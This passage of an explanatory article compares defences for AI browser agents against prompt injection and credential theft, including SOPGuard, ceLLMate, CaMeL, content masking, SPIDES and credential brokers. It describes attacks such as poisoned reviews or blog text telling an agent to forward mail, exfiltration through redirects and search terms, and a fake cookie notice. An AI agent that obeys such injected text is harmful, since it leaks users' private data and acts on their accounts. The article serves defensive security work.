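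Parker acknowledges that Google began with a simpler version that tracked only read-writable origins. The article does not report how many attacks succeed against the design.

### Why a list of allowed sites isn't enough

An allowed site can redirect the browser to one that isn't allowed. Tencent's researchers used such a redirect to reach an AI company's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites redirects as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, and adds that strict lists cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

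Attackers can also extract data through allowed sites. Trail of Bits had an agent search Google for a user's private data together with some very rare terms. Google shows website owners which searches lead to their sites, so an attacker whose site ranked for the rare terms could have read the data. A list of allowed sites also can't exclude the travel site's guest reviews, because the agent has to use the travel site.

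OpenAI checks the exact address the agent wants to open, instead of the site. An independent crawler with no access to users' conversations collects public addresses. If the crawler has already found an address, the agent can open it automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. Chrome also restricts addresses written by its model to known public ones.

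This check stops an attacker from having the agent add a login code to the end of an address. In principle, though, an attacker could still learn the code from which public pages the agent visits. The attacker could publish 60 ordinary pages, one for each digit in each position of a six-digit code, wait for the crawler to find them, and then have the agent visit the six that match the code. As OpenAI describes it, the check covers one address at a time, so stopping this attack would take another defence. OpenAI also warns that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

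Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule, modelled on the same-origin policy. An agent that has read content from one origin may send requests only to that origin, and an agent that has read content from two or more origins may send no requests. This would prevent the blog from making the agent use the mail account, but it would also stop the hotel agent after its second website.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a more flexible version called SOPGuard. It records which origin each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. They first measured how often existing agents moved private data to a page containing an injection. Adding up their results for Atlas gives 99 leaks in 150 runs. With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, leaked nothing in the same kind of test and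 took 2% to 6% longer.

SOPGuard handles text that moves between sites well, but not text that stays on one site. If the agent follows an instruction in a guest review to post the user's booking details in a public reply, the data never leaves the travel site, so SOPGuard raises no warning. But it interrupts the agent for copying the conference dates from the mail site to the travel site, even though the user wants them copied.

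### Checking requests instead of clicks

A rule about clicks is hard to write because the same click can open a message or delete it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that rules about navigation are easy to get around. An agent blocked from going straight to Hacker News searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

One isolation design checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, which have clearer meanings. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that translates these requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site or another trusted party also writes a set of possible rules. A model selects the rules a task needs from the user's instruction alone, the user confirms them, and a browser extension blocks any request those rules don't allow.

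Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking separately from the model's judgement by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for software projects, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. With ceLLMate running, a series of 11 page visits took 7% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap.

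Models don't always select the right rules for ceLLMate to enforce. Three models chose exactly the right rules in at least 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a spending limit, they got both the rules and the value right 81% to 97% of the time. The rules can also have gaps. A limit of $50 per order allows two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

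ceLLMate can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the user has allowed. If the hotel agent may make one booking under €600, a poisoned review can still influence which room it books. ceLLMate also grants no access when the user doesn't name a website, so it would refuse "find me a hotel in Lisbon" until the user said where to look.

### Making the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a privileged model writes a program using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't choose any actions. A malicious page can therefore give the agent false information, but it can't add a step that forwards the user's mail.

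Planning for a real screen is difficult because the planner has to prepare for every pop-up and failed click without seeing any of them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instructed the planner to write steps that observe the screen, check whether it matches an expected state, and only then act. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

On OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks, an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks that a program could check. With the protection, it completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts. It completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which is closer to what most users would see. In tests with a smaller agent, the protected version used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, as the unprotected version.

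A page can also trick the agent into taking the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan included dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the result, but neither defence reliably stopped such attacks. This weakness matters in practice because real agents usually accept cookie banners.

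*CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, adds a way to verify security policies before the agent acts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), another successor, shows that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents delegate work to one another, because an injection that one agent reads can influence what another does.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

Malicious text is hardest for these designs to handle when it appears on a site the agent must use. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page. If the agent needs to know what a review contains, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. These formats prevent the model from passing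 on an instruction such as "Forward the user's mail".

On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, and the typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. None of the injected instructions worked. Marking the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit took only 15 to 30 rules per site, and a model could infer most of the boundaries from a page's structure. But the guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest, so it doesn't cover an unknown hotel's own website.

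A short answer can still be false. If a fake review claims that a hotel has no heating, the quarantined model may accurately repeat the claim, and the agent may book elsewhere. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested six such attacks on the masking system, and 43% to 63% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

SPIDES tracks what the agent has read. Website owners label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list who may receive any private information in it. The agent first sees placeholders for untrusted text and private data, and it can reveal what they hide. Once it has read untrusted text, it needs the user's approval for any click or submission on a site where the user might have an account. It also needs approval to send private data to any site not listed as a recipient.

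Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked test websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst about the model: once it had read an attacker's instructions, the attacker chose its actions. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard. Combining their results for tasks that did and didn't depend on hidden data gives these completion rates:

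| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the model. Without SPIDES, the provider's safety filter had blocked some responses when the model received them. A task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, about twice as much as without a defence.

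The perfect score depends on correct labels, a browser free of exploits, and a user who recognises every unsafe request for approval, a step the researchers simulated. Website owners would also have to add the labels and keep them up to date. Still, this is the best result so far against same-site text, and it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Wu and colleagues found that filtering what the model receives and tying its plans to the user's goal both improved security in ordinary agents, which gives the general approach some support.

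### Passwords that the model never receives

A credential broker is a program outside the model that stores passwords and uses them on the agent's behalf. In *CapSeal* (2026), the agent receives a limited permission to make a certain kind of request, and the broker adds the secret to each request before sending it. Chrome uses Google Password Manager as its broker, and the user must confirm before the agent signs in with it.

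The broker also has to check where each password is going, which Browser Use failed to do in the attack by Mudryi and colleagues. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of whether agents give account details to phishing sites, uses a suitably strict rule that only the service's official host name, over a valid encrypted connection, may receive its credentials. Autofill can be risky even on the right page. *LoginTrap* cites earlier research in which browsers filled in form fields that the user couldn't see.

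A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device creates for one website. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the browser supplies the site's address during sign-in, so a passkey for a travel site won't work on an imitation. The paper proposes agent credentials that are similarly tied to hardware.

Giving the passwords to a second model protects them less than keeping them out of any model's context. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a "credential manager" that is itself a language model, instructed never to reveal a password, even when asked. The passwords are safe only if the model follows those instructions.

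None of these methods protects the session that starts once the agent has signed in.

### Sessions bound to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials, a Chrome feature, make a copied cookie much less useful. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that Chrome creates a pair of keys when the user signs in and protects them with the computer's security chip. The website can then ask during the session for proof that the browser is still on the same device, which an attacker using the copied cookie on another computer can't supply.

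In April, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that the feature was available to all Windows users of Chrome 146 and that a macOS version was planned. In May, Google turned it on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office software (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Other websites have to add support themselves.

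*To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes malware that reads cookies from a browser's files or memory and sends them elsewhere. Device-bound session credentials address this kind of theft, but they don't stop an attacker from using the account through the compromised browser while the malware is there. They also have no effect on injected text, since the agent acts on the device the credentials are bound to.

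Binding a session to a device also conflicts with loading saved cookies into a new virtual machine for each task. If the session's key stays in one machine's security chip, the cookies won't keep working in the next machine. The operator then has to keep the same machine for longer or ask the user to sign in again.

### Asking the user first

Confirmation works best when the user can easily judge what the agent is about to do. "Book two nights at this hotel for €380" is easier to check than "Continue?" OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a good way to apply this to data leaks. When the agent is about to send information from the conversation to another company, ChatGPT either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks them to confirm.

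People can't check everything, though. SPIDES needed 1.84 approvals per completed task. At that rate, the 1,350 tasks that the exposure estimate assumes for a year of heavy use would require about 2,500 approvals, or about seven a day. Most would be harmless, and a user who gets used to approving them may approve a harmful one. The request must also appear where a page or an extension can't answer it. LayerX exploited the lack of this protection in Claude for Chrome.

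Vendors differ on when an agent must ask the user before acting. At the end of 2025, according to Wiz's review, Claude for Chrome always asked before publishing or sharing data, blocked high-risk sites such as banks, and let users set permissions for each site. Since August 2026, Claude has by default approved actions it judges safe without asking. Perplexity's Comet asked only when its detector flagged an action, and the agent in Dia, another AI browser, couldn't visit new sites by itself. OpenAI required confirmation for emails and purchases in Atlas. It has since moved Atlas's browser features into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

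### The designs compared

The table shows what each design adds to an up-to-date Chrome with site isolation. "Others only" means the design protects accounts the agent isn't signed in to, but not the ones it is using.

| Design | Page exploit | Sandbox escape | Cross-site text | Same-site text | Main loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New virtual machine, signed in | No | Others only | Others only | No | Repeated sign-ins |
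| Remote browser, signed in | No | Others only | Others only | No | Provider holds the sessions |
| Separate profile, signed in | No | No | Others only | No | A second sign-in |
| Signed out, on the user's computer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No use of accounts |
| Signed out, in a separate machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No use of accounts |
| Chrome's origin sets and critic | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Some sites out of reach |
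| SOPGuard | No | No | Yes, if the user judges well | No | Interruptions between sites |
| ceLLMate | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Needs sitemaps and named sites |
| CaMeL for computer use | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Many tasks fail |
| SPIDES | No | No | Yes, if labels and approvals are right | Same | Needs labels, costs twice as much |
| Credential broker | No | Passwords, not sessions | Passwords only | Passwords only | Some sign-ins need approval |
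| Device-bound session | Partly | Stops use elsewhere | No | No | Sessions can't move |
| User confirmation | No | No | Partly | Partly | Time and attention |

The designs that restrict what the agent can read or do all assume that the browser has not been compromised, but the designs that isolate the machine do not stop the model from misusing any account inside it. An agent that has to use accounts therefore needs at least one of each kind.

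### Booking the hotel

The safest arrangement splits the hotel task so that no browser both reads the open web and holds an account:

1. The user types in the conference dates, and the agent never opens the mail account.
2. An agent in a new, signed-out virtual machine searches for hotels and reads the hotels' sites, the reviews and the blog. It returns only names and prices in a fixed format, and the operator deletes the machine.
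3. The user picks a hotel from this list.
4. A second new machine opens the travel site. The user signs in with a passkey or through a broker, and the agent may visit only the travel site and its payment page. Its software hides guest reviews and allows one booking below a set price.
5. The user checks the hotel, dates and total in a window that the page can't control, and approves the payment. The agent then signs out, and the operator deletes the machine.

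The fixed format matters because free text from the search could carry an injection to the agent that makes the booking, as in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

A page exploit or sandbox escape on a hostile hotel's site would now reach a machine with no accounts on it. The blog could contain an instruction to forward the user's mail, but no browser in the task is signed in to the mail account. If the poisoned review got past the filter on the travel site, it could at worst lead the agent to try to change the booking, which the price limit or the user could block. The main remaining danger to the accounts is an exploit delivered through the travel site during the few minutes when the agent is signed in. False reviews can still lead the user to a bad hotel.

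Suppose an agent visits 10,000 pages a year, 9,000 of them while signed out and 1,000 on known sites such as the travel site. By a rough calculation using the middle values from the exposure estimate, the split could reduce successful injections from 105 per million agents to about 1.5, before counting the review filter and the user's approval.

If the user types the dates, the agent also never opens links in their email, which were by far the riskiest visits in that estimate. If the user wanted the agent to find the dates instead, a third machine that can read the user's mail but not send any could return only the two dates.

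No product described here offers the whole arrangement, but people can get most of the benefit now by having a signed-out cloud browser find the hotels and then booking one themselves.
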